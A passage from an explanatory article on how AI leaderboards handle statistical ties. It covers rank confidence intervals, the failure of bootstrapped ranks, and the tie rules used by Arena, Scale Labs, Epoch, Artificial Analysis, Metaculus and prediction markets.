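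Economists dealt with the same problem long before AI leaderboards existed. The usual theory of preferences assumed that indifference is transitive, so a person who is indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, is also indifferent between A and C. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, dropped that assumption because people can't detect arbitrarily small differences in how much they like things. In the usual illustration, a person prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. If 401 cups run from one cube to five, each with a hundredth of a cube more than the last, the person can't taste the difference between any two neighbours but still prefers the first cup to the last.

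In the simplest kind of semiorder, each item has a value, and one item ranks above another only if its value is higher by more than a fixed threshold. On a leaderboard, the smallest significant gap acts as the threshold. "Beats" is still transitive, so if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. The problem is easy to miss in a sorted table because it affects only ties, where A can tie with B and B with C even though A beats C.

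Ties on leaderboards can be even messier because the threshold varies from pair to pair. Suppose three established models have scores of 1520, 1510 and 1500, each with a margin of ±3, so that each clearly beats the next. A new model with a score of 1510 and a margin of ±15 is tied with all three. This couldn't happen with a single fixed threshold, because the two clear wins would put the best and worst of the established models more than twice the threshold apart, and no model could be within the threshold of both.

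More data shrinks these statistical thresholds and may resolve a particular case, but it can't remove the problem when an indifference margin defines ties. Even with perfect measurements, a two-point margin would tie a model at 80 with one at 78.5, and the model at 78.5 with one at 77, while the model at 80 would beat the model at 77.

### Three ways to assign positions anyway

One fix is to form a leading group from the top-scoring model and every model that the test can't distinguish from it. The best remaining model then starts the next group, and so on down the table. Another fix is to put two models in the same group if any series of ties connects them. The third is to report a range of positions for each model instead of groups.

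The table applies the three repairs to the five models after Holm's correction, with standard competition ranking for the groups.

| Model | Score | Grouped around the leader | Chained | Range of positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80.0 | 1 | 1 | 1–2 |
| B | 78.8 | 1 | 1 | 1–3 |
| C | 76.7 | 3 | 1 | 2–4 |
| D | 76.1 | 3 | 1 | 3–4 |
| E | 70.0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Grouping around the leader suits a first-place claim because it compares every model with the leader. For lower places, it is arbitrary. B and C are two places apart, although the test can't separate them. If A's developer withdrew it from the leaderboard, B would lead, and C would tie with B and move from third place to joint first. The result also depends on how precisely the leader has been measured. A new leader has a wide margin of error, so more models tie with it than with a well-measured leader on the same score.

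Chaining never separates two tied models, but it can group very unequal ones. Here D shares first place with A despite a gap of 3.9 points and a p-value of 0.0001. On a crowded leaderboard, the chain can become very long. Chaining the overlapping score intervals in Neuhof and Benjamini's Arena data would put the models from 9th to 32nd place in a single group. The first and last of those 24 models are 67 points apart, which means the better one would win about 60% of the votes between them. Chaining is hard to defend for first-place claims, since a model could be "joint first" after clearly losing to the leader.

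A range is the best of the three because it doesn't impose groups that aren't there. No model is significantly better than B (*a* = 0), and three models, including B itself, are tied with it (*t* = 3), so B's range runs from *a* + 1, or first, to *a* + *t*, or third. The two ends are the standard and modified competition ranks, calculated separately for each model. Rank (upper bound) is the best end of such a range when models count as tied if their intervals overlap, so a company that quotes it alone is giving its model's best case.

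A range doesn't fit in a headline, and an automatic system that has to pick one model needs a further rule. Avelar Menendez and colleagues recommend accepting a partial order, in which some pairs of models are left unordered, rather than breaking ties arbitrarily.

### Rank confidence intervals

A range of positions becomes a rank confidence interval if it contains the model's true position with a stated probability, such as 95%. A model's true position is the one it would have if there were no noise in the scores. Holm described a way to build such intervals in a 2013 technical report, by counting tests. Mogstad, Romano, Shaikh and Wilhelm published a closely related method in 2024. Neuhof and Benjamini apply the counting method to AI models. With *M* models and position 1 as the best, it works as follows:

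1. For every pair, run two one-sided tests, one for whether the first model is better and one for whether the second is.
2. Take one model, say C. Collect the *M* − 1 p-values for "this other model is better than C" and apply Holm's procedure with a total error allowance of 2.5%.
3. C's best possible position is 1 plus the number of models that come out as significantly better.
4. Collect the *M* − 1 p-values for "this other model is worse than C" and apply Holm's procedure again, also at 2.5%.
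5. C's worst possible position is *M* minus the number of models that come out as significantly worse.
6. Repeat for the other models.

(Neuhof and Benjamini number positions from the worst model upwards, so anyone who uses their code has to reverse the result.)

In the example, only A is significantly better than C, so C can't be higher than second. Only E is significantly worse, so C can't be lower than fourth (5 − 1). The table above shows the same range.

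If Holm's procedure makes no false findings for C, every model it counts as better or worse than C really is, so C's true position lies inside the range. The two error allowances of 2.5% add up to a chance of at most 5% that it makes a false finding, so the range contains C's true position at least 95% of the time. Missing a real difference makes the range wider but doesn't weaken this guarantee.

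Mogstad and colleagues replace the p-values with confidence intervals for the differences, made wide enough that they should all be correct at once. A model counts as better than C if the whole interval for its lead over C is above zero. *Ranking Inferences Based on the Top Choice of Multiway Comparisons* (2022) applies the same idea to data in which people pick a favourite from several options, and Avelar Menendez and colleagues apply it to votes on AI models.

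These intervals also remove most of the need to choose a numbering rule. If several models are truly equal, *An improvement of Tukey's HSD with application to ranking institutions* (2017) gives each of them all the places they share, because a tiny change in performance could put any of them in any of those places. Others use the middle place, which is fractional ranking. According to *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (2024), a Mogstad-type interval covers any "reasonable" definition of a tied rank. Standard, modified, ordinal and fractional ranks all lie between *a* + 1 and *a* + *t*, so they should qualify. Dense ranks can fall outside, because dense ranking counts each higher score only once, however many models share it.

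### Coverage for one model or for all of them

The six steps above give marginal coverage, which means that each model's interval, taken alone, has at least a 95% chance of containing the model's true position. On a leaderboard of 427 models, about 21 intervals could still be wrong. Simultaneous coverage is stronger because it guarantees a 95% chance that all the intervals are right.

To get simultaneous intervals, Neuhof and Benjamini put all the one-sided tests into a single run of Holm's procedure at 5%, then count as before. With five models, that run includes 20 tests, whereas the marginal version used sets of four. Both versions give the same intervals for the five example models, but the simultaneous intervals are typically wider on larger tables.

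Which version to use depends on how someone picked the model. A company that wants to know its own model's rank chose that model before seeing the results, so marginal coverage is enough. A journalist who writes about whichever model came top chose it by its score, and top-scoring models are more likely than others to have been lucky. Marginal intervals don't account for this, but simultaneous intervals do, because if all the intervals are right, the one for the selected model is right too.

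Most first-place claims are of the journalist's kind. Simultaneous intervals apply directly to these claims, because the models whose intervals include position 1 form a set that contains the truly best model with at least 95% probability. In the example, the set is A and B. Someone could then write that none of C, D and E is the best of the five, and that the data don't show whether A or B is.

### Why resampling the ranks fails

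A more obvious way to get a range of positions is to bootstrap the ranks instead of the scores. The analyst ranks the models again after each redraw of the questions or votes, then reports the middle 95% of each model's positions. This takes a few lines of code and often gives attractively narrow ranges.

Unfortunately, the bootstrap is unreliable when models are tied, which is when the range is most needed. Xie, Singh and Zhang (2009), in *Confidence Intervals for Population Ranks in the Presence of Ties*, warned that bootstrap and Bayesian intervals for ranks may contain the true rank less often than intended if there are ties or near ties. Their data came from 79 health care facilities for US veterans. *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions* (2018) notes that Hall and Miller also pointed out this failure in 2009.

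Near ties make this a practical concern. Two AI models are unlikely to be exactly equal, but many are so close that we can't distinguish their gap from zero with the data. *Confidence Intervals for Recursive Journal Impact Factors* (2022), which summarizes the result of Xie and colleagues, attributes the problem to ranks jumping a whole place when one model passes another, even though the scores change smoothly.

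If ten models are equally good, each could occupy any place from first to tenth, so a correct interval for each is 1 to 10. In any actual sample, one model comes top by luck. The bootstrap resamples from that sample, so the lucky model stays near the top in almost every repetition and practically never comes tenth. The bootstrap therefore reports a range such as 1 to 4, which is too narrow because the model's lead is due to luck, not skill. With only two equal models the problem hardly shows, because a model needs a very large lucky lead to come first in every repetition.

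In June 2026 Neuhof and Benjamini measured the size of the effect in a simulation. They generated scores for 10 or 30 artificial models with known true positions, and created ties by giving some of the models the same true score. Each model had either 10 or 200 measurements. They then calculated bootstrap intervals and the test-based intervals described above, at intended levels of 90%, 95% and 98%, and checked how often the intervals contained the true ranks. These are the averages:

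| Method | Without ties | With ties |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap of the ranks | 98.4% | 66.1% |
| Counted tests with Holm's procedure | 99.9% | 98.4% |

Collecting more data didn't solve the problem. The bootstrap's intended coverage was 95%, but with ties among 30 models, its actual coverage was about 57% with 10 measurements per model and about the same with 200. With 10 models, coverage rose only from 71% to about 77%. This fits the explanation, because extra measurements can't separate models that are truly equal, and a larger group of equal models needs a wider interval.

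The simulation tests the bootstrap somewhat strictly because it uses Neuhof and Benjamini's definition, under which an interval is correct only if it contains every place that the tied models share. The bootstrap would fail less often if an interval had to contain only one of those places. Still, a first-place claim needs the strict definition, because the question is whether a model that appears to be first could just as well be fourth.

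The test-based intervals are wider than necessary, with 99.9% coverage where 95% would do. In the noisiest setting with 30 models, 10 measurements each and no ties, the average test-based interval at the 95% level spanned half the table. The bootstrap interval spanned a fifth and still reached 96% coverage. With 200 measurements per model, the test-based interval spanned 9% of the table and the bootstrap interval 5%.

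Resampling can narrow the test-based intervals if it is applied to the differences between models instead of their ranks. This means removing the average differences, resampling what is left, and seeing how large a gap chance alone produces. The resulting limits account for how the models' errors vary together, while Holm's procedure has to allow for the worst case. Neuhof and Benjamini note that this usually gives narrower intervals, which are valid if the sample is large enough.

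## Finding out which rule a leaderboard uses

The leaderboards that make the news mostly use simpler rules than these, and readers often have to hunt for them.

### Where to look

If no number repeats in the column of positions, the leaderboard either uses ordinal ranking or has no ties. If two models share first place, a 3 after them suggests standard competition ranking and a 2 suggests dense ranking. A sequence such as 1, 1, 1, 1, 3, which none of the five numbering rules can produce, points to a rule that compares confidence intervals. So does a model ranked above one that has a higher score.

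A reader looking for the exact rule can check the column header, then the method page, then any technical report, and finally the code. For example, Scale Labs' *SEAL Showdown Methodology*, the public page for a leaderboard based on votes, mentions Elo-style scores and confidence intervals but gives no ranking formula. The formula is in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), a PDF linked from that page.

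A changelog can also leave out a change to the ranking rule. Arena changed its rule on 14 November 2025 and announced the change in a blog post, but its changelog for that day lists only a new video model.

When the description is missing or unclear, a reader can work out the positions of a few neighbouring models from the printed scores and intervals. This takes a few minutes and sometimes turns up a mistake in the leaderboard.

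### Arena's old rule

Chiang and colleagues set out Arena's earlier rule in 2024. They define true positions by applying standard competition ranking to the true scores. Since nobody knows those, Arena published an approximate rank, now usually called rank (upper bound):

rank (upper bound) of M = 1 + the number of models whose interval lies wholly above M's

Any number of models could share a position under this rule. A model ranked first if no other model was clearly better, even if several had higher scores.

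Chiang and colleagues also showed that the rule never understates a model's performance as long as every interval contains its model's true score. However, the rule can greatly overstate a model's performance.

The guarantee needs score intervals with simultaneous coverage, so Chiang and colleagues built a joint confidence region. They also note that swapping the ends of the intervals gives the opposite guarantee, that no model is ranked too high. Arena didn't show the rank computed this way until late the following year.

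### Arena's new rule

In November 2025, LMArena (2025), as the company then called itself, replaced the shared positions with two figures. The first is the raw rank, the model's place when all models are sorted by score. Every model gets its own number, so this is ordinal ranking. The second is the rank spread, which runs from the best to the worst position that the intervals allow:

best position of M = 1 + the number of models whose lower end is above M's upper end

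worst position of M = 1 + the number of other models whose upper end is above M's lower end

LMArena illustrates this with five models, A to E, where C has the third-highest score. Only A's interval lies entirely above C's, so C's best possible position is second. The intervals of all four other models extend above the lower end of C's, so C's worst possible position is fifth.

The published formula for a model's worst position omits the word "other", so it also counts the model itself, whose upper end is always above its own lower end. Anyone who programs the formula literally will get a worst position one place too far down. The worked example leaves the model itself out of the count.

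The best position is the old rank (upper bound). The two ends of the spread are the *a* + 1 and *a* + *t* of the earlier sections, where two models count as tied if their intervals overlap. This test makes the spread a cautious range, because for a model to reach its best position, its true score would have to be at the top of its interval while every other model's was at the bottom. Arena gives no probability that the spread contains the true position, so it isn't a confidence interval for the rank.

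LMArena also says that two models are tied if their rank spreads overlap. This test is looser than checking whether their intervals overlap, so two models can count as tied even when their intervals don't overlap. In the mid-November 2026 table, for example, Gemini 4 Carbon's interval is entirely above Claude Opus 5.5's, but both rank spreads include third place. Readers can find out whether two models are tied by comparing their scores and intervals rather than their rank spreads.

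### What the change did to first place

LMArena's announcement includes a case where the change of rule decided which model was first. Four models had a rank spread that included 1: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 with extended reasoning, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with and without extended reasoning. The old rule ranked all four joint first. The new rule ranks Gemini 2.5 Pro first because it has the highest score, and puts the three Claude models lower, although the scores and intervals stayed the same.

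LMArena gave two reasons for the change. It considered the new ranks easier to interpret, with the raw ranking as its best estimate of the true order. It also thought the old rule favoured models with wide intervals, particularly new ones with few votes, which could be joint first largely because their scores were uncertain.

The second reason is a good one, but the raw rank doesn't entirely remove the advantage of having few votes. Among several equally good models, the one with the fewest votes has the noisiest score, so it is the most likely to come either first or last in the group, with an equal chance of each.

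The drawback is that the rank no longer shows ties. Under the old rule, someone who copied only the rank column would see four models in first place. Now they see one, and have to read a second column to learn that three others might be as good. But for readers who look at both columns, the raw rank and the spread are more informative than the old rank.

The change also makes ranks from before mid-November 2025 hard to compare with later ones. A model that ranked first in October and fourth in December may have fallen behind, or it may already have been fourth by score in October.

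### Scale Labs and rank (upper bound)

Arena's old rule is still in use elsewhere. Scale Labs' *MASK*, the leaderboard for a test of whether models lie under pressure, prints the definition of rank (upper bound) above its results. These are the first seven entries in the order the page lists them, with the count worked out from the intervals:

| Score | Interval | Models clearly better | Rank (upper bound) |
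|---|---|---|---|
| 96.28 ± 0.41 | 95.87–96.69 | 0 | 1 |
| 96.13 ± 0.57 | 95.56–96.70 | 0 | 1 |
| 95.33 ± 2.29 | 93.04–97.62 | 0 | 1 |
| 94.20 ± 1.79 | 92.41–95.99 | 0 | 1 |
| 92.53 ± 1.25 | 91.28–93.78 | 2 | 3 |
| 91.73 ± 2.01 | 89.72–93.74 | 2 | 3 |
| 92.00 ± 0.86 | 91.14–92.86 | 3 | 4 |

Four models share first place here, and the next rank is 3. Standard competition ranking would make it 5 and dense ranking 2. This leaderboard instead sets each model's rank at one more than the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. The fifth model's interval lies below those of the top two but overlaps those of the third and fourth, so its rank is 3. No model ranks second because none has exactly one model clearly above it.

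So "third" on this leaderboard means that two models are clearly better, although four have higher scores. A company could truthfully write "ranked third" about the model with the fifth-highest score.

The last two rows show how a wide interval can improve a model's position. The model with 92.00 points ranks below the one with 91.73 because its margin is smaller. Its upper end is 92.86, below the third model's lower end of 93.04. With its neighbour's margin of ±2.01, it would also have been third. With a margin of ±3.9, it would have been joint first despite being more than four points behind the leader. Under this rule, a developer whose model is a little behind would do better if the testers measured it less precisely.

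When a lower-scoring model ranks above a higher-scoring one, that is a reliable sign that the leaderboard ranks by intervals and that their widths differ. If all intervals were equally wide, the model with the higher score would also have the higher upper end, so it couldn't rank below the other.

Recomputing the ranks also reveals an apparent error. Further down, the page lists a model with a score of 86.33 ± 0.76 in fifth place. The top of that range is 87.09, and nine models have ranges that start above it, so by the page's definition the model should be tenth. The fifth-place rank may be left over from an earlier version of the table.

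Scale AI uses the same rule for SEAL Showdown, where people vote on answers during their own conversations. In September 2025, the positions of its 13 models were 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 8, 8, 8, 9, 12 and 12. A preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro was fourth with six models above it, and the model directly below it was eighth. Most of this four-place gap comes from the rule, not from a large drop in quality. Gemini's interval overlapped those of three models above it, so the rule ignored those three when setting Gemini's position. It counted them for the eighth-placed model, whose interval didn't overlap theirs.

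The report also misstates its ranking rule in one sentence, describing rank as the number of competitors a model outperforms, which would put the best model last. The next sentence gives the correct rule, which the published positions follow. Under that rule, a model that *n* competitors outperform ranks *n* + 1.

### Epoch's index and the length of a lead

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score and gives more weight to the most informative ones. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

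Epoch publishes 90% intervals with its scores instead of the usual 95%. A 90% interval is about a sixth narrower, so two models can look separate on Epoch's charts when their 95% intervals would overlap.

Epoch AI also reports how long models have led the index. By its count, GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023, and the longest lead since then, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days. The ranking rule is at the end of the page, under assumptions and limitations. Epoch ranks models by their scores alone and treats any increase as a change at the top. It adds that some leads ended on differences within the confidence intervals, and that several would be moderately longer if only significant changes counted.

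Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's lead with a score only 0.32 points higher, according to Epoch AI data from 1 September 2026. GPT-4 has a score of 126.19, with an interval from 120.78 to 130.06. Claude 3 Opus has 126.51, with an interval from 122.14 to 128.87, which lies entirely within GPT-4's interval.

In the same data, the lead changes hands 17 times between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. The new leader's interval lies wholly above the old one's only twice, for o1-mini and o1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no intervals in the table, so this count uses their fixed scores. Testing the differences between scores, assuming independent errors, gives the same two. Scores rise over a year by far more than the margins of error, so the progress is real, but the data rarely show that a particular model overtook the one before it.

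Epoch's claim that GPT-4 had the longest lead still holds under a stricter rule, in which a lead ends only when a new model's interval lies wholly above the leader's. Under that rule, GPT-4 would have stayed in front until 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini. Its lead would have lasted 548 days instead of 352, which is still much longer than any later lead in the data.

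Claims about the current leader are less stable. Epoch fits all the scores together, so adding models or benchmark results can change older models' scores. On the page about GPT-4's long lead, which covers models up to June 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro leads with 161.29 points to Claude Fable 5's 161.00. In the September data, Fable 5 leads with 162.48 to GPT-5.5 Pro's 161.71. Fable 5 had never led the index before, but the new scores make it the leader from its release date. Both gaps are under one point, and each model's 90% interval in September was about six points wide.

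Anyone who quotes a position on this index should therefore give the date of the data as well as the score.

### Artificial Analysis and whole-number scores

Artificial Analysis announced Gemini 4 Carbon as the new number one on its Intelligence Index with a score of 59 and no margin of error. Souissi (2026) lists Carbon at 60 points and Claude Opus 5.5 at 59 for the week of 1 to 7 November 2026 in *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus*, a weekly survey of AI rankings for the French magazine *Le Monde Informatique*.

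Rounding alone makes a one-point lead imprecise. A score shown as 60 can be anything from 59.5 to just under 60.5, and one shown as 59 can be anything from 58.5 to just under 59.5, so the gap between the unrounded scores could be almost zero or almost two points. In general, if two rounded scores differ by *k* points, the unrounded ones differ by more than *k* − 1 and less than *k* + 1.

Carbon's apparent rise from 59 to 60 within two weeks has the same problem. It could reflect a change from 59.4 to 59.5.

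Larger gaps are still visible after rounding. On Artificial Analysis' separate index for coding agents, Opus 5.5 had 62 points and Carbon 59, so the unrounded gap was at least two points and Opus 5.5 certainly had the higher recorded score. To judge whether that order would hold with different test questions, readers need the margin of error, which rounding doesn't affect.

When two models have the same whole-number score, the leaderboard still has to list one first, probably by comparing the unrounded scores. Unless readers can see the decimals, they should treat the models as tied, and the exact size of a one-point lead as unknown.

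### Metaculus and a win without significance

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares professional human forecasters with AI systems, which it calls bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports on the latest round under a headline ending "Pros Beat Bots, Gap Remains Small". The team of ten professionals outscored a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question.

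According to the first finding under the headline, the win was "without significance", with a p-value of 0.935. The result is therefore a statistical tie, and "beat" describes only the order of the two scores.

The earlier rounds show how little the order reveals on its own:

| Round | Professionals' lead, points per question | Significant |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | 11.3 | yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | 8.9 | no |
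| First quarter 2025 | 17.7 | yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | 20.03 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | no |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 | no |

The professionals came first in all six rounds, but only three of those wins were statistically significant. Even the 8.9-point lead in late 2024, about 34 times the latest lead, wasn't significant. Significance depends as much on the variation between questions as on the size of the gap.

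The same caution applies to the trend. The change from 1.25 points to 0.26 is weak evidence that the bots are closing in, because Wilson gives it a p-value of 0.784. The much larger improvement since the second quarter of 2025 is better evidence that they have caught up.

The choice of team affected this summer's result more than any rule for ties could. A team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points behind the professionals, so a claim that "bots tied with professionals" refers to ten selected bots.

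Metaculus' practice is better than most because it puts the test result in the first paragraph. The risk is that people will quote only the headline.

### When money depends on a tie

Prediction markets let people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. Several have offered contracts on which model or company leads Arena's leaderboard. The contracts state how a tie is settled so that it's clear who gets paid, but their tie rules differ.

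Kalshi's *TOPMODEL*, a contract on the top model, uses rank (upper bound). If models share first place, the one with the higher Arena score wins. Any remaining tie goes to the model with more votes, then to the one released earlier. Kalshi's *TOPAI*, a contract on the top company, also uses rank (upper bound), but a tie for first doesn't pay out. Taken literally, that clause would stop a company from winning when its best model is tied for first with another of its own models.

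Polymarket uses other rules, which vary by contract. Struct's copy of the contract on which company will have the best model at the end of 2026 (*which company has best ai model end of 2026*) orders models by Arena rank, then by unrounded score, and finally alphabetically by company name. Its copy of the contract on whether the French company Mistral will reach number one (*will mistral have a 1 ai model by december 31 2026*) resolves to yes even if Mistral only ties for first.

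The table applies each of these clauses to the four models that shared first place before Arena's change, first with the old shared ranks and then with the raw ranks. It treats the Mistral contract's wording as if it applied to any company.

| Contract | Winner with shared ranks | Winner with raw ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, top model | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Kalshi, top company | no one | Google |
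| Polymarket, best model at a set date | Google | Google |
| Polymarket, company reaches first place | Google and Anthropic | Google |

The same scores could thus produce no winner, one winner or two. The results agree under the raw ranks only because raw ranks never tie. This also means that the tie clauses in the two Polymarket contracts for 2026 cover a case that Arena's rank column can no longer produce.

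An older Polymarket contract used the score column instead. In Accrue's October 2025 copy, *Which company has best AI model end of October?*, alphabetical order decides a tie for the top score, so that Google, for example, would beat xAI. The 2026 version compares unrounded scores first, so a company's name is much less likely to decide the result.

The Polymarket contracts also specify the leaderboard with "style control" off. Style control corrects for features such as the length and formatting of answers, and switching it on or off can change who leads. Scale AI found that its own version of the correction moved the Gemini 2.5 Pro preview from first to fourth on SEAL Showdown. Anyone checking a first-place claim needs to know which version of the leaderboard it refers to, as well as the rule for ties.

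### The rules side by side

| Leaderboard | What counts as a tie | Numbering rule | Where uncertainty is shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, before 14 November 2025 | overlapping 95% intervals | rank (upper bound), with shared positions | in the rank and beside the score |
| Arena, since then | nothing in the rank column; overlapping rank spreads elsewhere | ordinal, by score | in the rank spread and beside the score |
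| Scale Labs: MASK and SEAL Showdown | overlapping intervals | rank (upper bound), with shared positions | in the rank and beside the score |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | nothing; any higher score takes the lead | ordinal, by score | in 90% intervals, with a note on significance at the end of the page |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | no stated rule in the announcement | by score, presumably before rounding | no margin beside the announced score |
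| Metaculus, professionals against bots | a difference that isn't significant | the higher score "beats" the lower | in a p-value below the headline |

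## Checking the score and its interval before trusting the order

All of these rules take a model's score as given, and some also take its margin of error as given. Either number can be misleading in ways that no tie test can detect, because the test uses the same numbers.

### Draws among the votes

When an Arena voter presses "tie", the vote is a draw. A draw is weak evidence that the models are tied, because two very unequal models may both answer an easy question well. Draws are also common. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.37 million Arena votes up to September 2024, of which 20.4% were draws.

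Arena counts a draw as half a win for each model, but it could discard draws instead. Suppose A wins 400 votes against B, loses 200 and draws 400. With draws counted as half wins, A's win rate is 60%, which puts it 70 points ahead. Without the draws, its win rate is 66.7% and its lead grows to 120 points.

With only two models, the order is the same either way. With three, it can change. Suppose X and Y have each met a third model, Z, in 100 votes:

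| Model | Wins | Losses | Draws | Win rate, draws as half wins | Win rate without draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50 | 30 | 20 | 60.0% | 62.5% |
| Y | 35 | 20 | 45 | 57.5% | 63.6% |

X ranks above Y if draws count as half wins, and below Y if they don't count at all.

The remaining option is to give draws a probability of their own. The Rao-Kupper model, from 1967, assumes that people can't tell two competitors apart when the difference between them is below some threshold. The Davidson model, from 1970, ties the chance of a draw to the geometric mean of the two competitors' strengths. With *d* for A's score minus B's, *r* for 10^(*d*/400), and *ν* for a number that sets how common draws are, the formulas are:

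| Model | A wins | B wins | Draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao-Kupper | *r* / (*r* + *ν*) | 1 / (1 + *νr*) | whatever remains |
| Davidson | *r* / (*r* + 1 + *ν*√*r*) | 1 / (*r* + 1 + *ν*√*r*) | *ν*√*r* / (*r* + 1 + *ν*√*r*) |

Under both the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models, draws become rarer as the score gap widens. If equally rated AI models draw 20% of the time, two that are 200 points apart draw about 15% of the time under Rao-Kupper and 18% under Davidson. The Davidson model still counts a draw as half a win for each side when estimating scores, so it would also put X above Y.

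Ameli and colleagues fitted 30 versions of these models to the Arena votes. With a single *ν* for all pairs, the errors on draws exceeded 10%. Letting the frequency of draws vary by model cut these errors about a hundredfold. The top positions still changed little across the versions, while weaker models moved more. The order depended more on whether a version allowed for related performance between models than on how it handled draws.

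In *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared counting a draw as half a win for each model with discarding draws. Discarding them left the ranking unchanged on three public datasets. In the researchers' own dataset of 45 models, two pairs of models swapped places, and the average interval became about 5% wider because fewer votes remained. The voters were AI models acting as judges, so these results may not apply to human voters.

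Two swaps among 45 models is a small change to a ranking, but a single swap at the top would undo a first-place claim.

Some evidence also weighs against treating draws as a sign of equal strength. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, replayed three sets of Arena votes in order and predicted each vote from the scores so far. Between 30% and 40% of the votes were draws. When they left the scores unchanged after each draw, their predictions improved slightly. With Bradley-Terry scores, for example, accuracy on votes about AI search tools rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Ignoring the same number of votes at random brought no such gain.

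Tang and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 rate the prompts behind 3,000 votes. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two models' scores made almost no difference, except that draws were slightly rarer among the most unequal tenth of pairs. This fits poorly with Rao-Kupper and Davidson, which both assume that closer scores make draws more likely. But the study measured predictions rather than leaderboard positions, and it updated the scores after every vote instead of fitting all votes together as Arena does, so it doesn't settle whether any model on Arena would change position.

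### Judges who aren't equally reliable

Who judges the models can affect their ranking more than how ties are counted. Xu and colleagues estimated a weight for each AI judge, based on how strongly its choices followed differences in quality. In a set of early Chatbot Arena conversations, GPT-4 ranked third, behind two Claude models, when all judges counted equally, but first when the weights were applied.

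That first place was a tie, since GPT-4 scored 0.728 and Claude-v1 scored 0.725, with intervals of about 0.21 either way. The weighted ranking still agreed better with human votes overall, with a rank correlation of 0.996 against 0.970.

In the same study's simulations, when the analysis ignored differences in the judges' reliability, the 95% intervals contained the true scores less than 95% of the time. The problem got worse with more comparisons, because the extra data narrowed the intervals around inaccurate scores. A narrow margin of error on a leaderboard is therefore reassuring only if the method behind the score is sound.

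### What counts as one observation

A margin of error is an estimate of how much a score might change if the test were repeated with new material. The analyst has to decide what counts as new material, and that choice can determine which models are tied.

Neuhof and Benjamini tested this on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, using the answers of 15 models. They took 100 questions from each subject, and each model had answered every question under 100 different prompt wordings. That makes 570,000 answers per model. They ran the paired test on the same answers with three definitions of an observation:

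| One observation | Number | What the test generalises to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| a single answer | 570,000 | only this set of questions and wordings | models clearly separated |
| a model's average for one wording | 100 | new wordings of the prompt | much the same |
| a model's average for one subject | 57 | new subjects and their questions | positions overlap, and three models could each be fourth |

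All three rows have the same average gap between two models, but the standard error of that gap differs. Suppose A leads B by one percentage point, and A's lead varies from subject to subject with a standard deviation of five points. The standard error is 5/√57, or 0.66 points, so the lead is 1.5 standard errors and the models are tied. If the standard deviation between single answers is 50 points, the standard error is 50/√570,000, or 0.07 points, and the same lead is 15 standard errors.

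The second calculation exaggerates how much evidence there is. A model that knows a fact will probably get the question right under most of the 100 wordings, so the other 99 answers add much less information than answers to 99 new questions would.

Subjects give wider, overlapping ranges because models have different strengths in different subjects. The smaller number of subjects doesn't explain the overlap, since the models stayed separate when Neuhof and Benjamini drew only 57 of the 100 wordings at random.

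Some subjects also barely distinguish the models. Almost all 15 models were equivalent in virology, while several distinct groups appeared in clinical knowledge. Neuhof and Benjamini classed 27 of the 57 subjects as uninformative because at least 14 of the 15 models ranked in the top three. An overall lead on MMLU therefore depends heavily on the other 30 subjects.

The right definition of an observation depends on the claim. Most people who quote a benchmark mean something closer to "A is the most knowledgeable model" than to "A scored highest on these MMLU questions". The broader claim, unlike the narrower one, requires the result to generalise to new subjects, so the analyst should treat subjects as the observations and accept the ties that follow.

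### When the leader depends on the prompt

Scores based on votes have a similar problem, because they average over whatever people happened to ask. Suppose A wins 56% of its votes against B on coding prompts, but only 46% on everything else. A wins 51% overall and ranks higher if half the prompts are about coding, but wins 48% and ranks lower if only a fifth are. More votes would narrow the margin of error around either figure without showing which mix of prompts suits a particular user.

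Avelar Menendez and colleagues measured how much this matters with about 140,000 Arena votes, from which they selected ten models and left out the draws. Arena's data tags each prompt with up to ten categories, and their method lets each model's score change with the tags. These are the leaders for prompts with a single tag, with 95% rank confidence intervals:

| Category | Leader by score | Leader's possible positions | Models that could be first |
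|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen-Max | 1–4 | 4 |
| Creative writing | DeepSeek-R1 | 1–7 | 6 |
| Complexity | ChatGPT-4o | 1–5 | 5 |
| Creativity | Grok-4 | 1–2 | 2 |
| Domain knowledge | Grok-4 | 1–5 | 5 |
| Problem solving | DeepSeek-R1 | 1–8 | 8 |
| Real world | ChatGPT-4o | 1–4 | 4 |
| Specificity | Grok-4 | 1 | 1 |
| Technical accuracy | ChatGPT-4o | 1–6 | 6 |
| Math | Qwen-Max | 1–7 | 6 |

Four models lead at least one category, but only Grok-4's lead on specificity rules out every rival. Even that result needs some caution because the intervals have marginal coverage. Up to five in 100 could be wrong, and this is the most striking of exactly 100 intervals.

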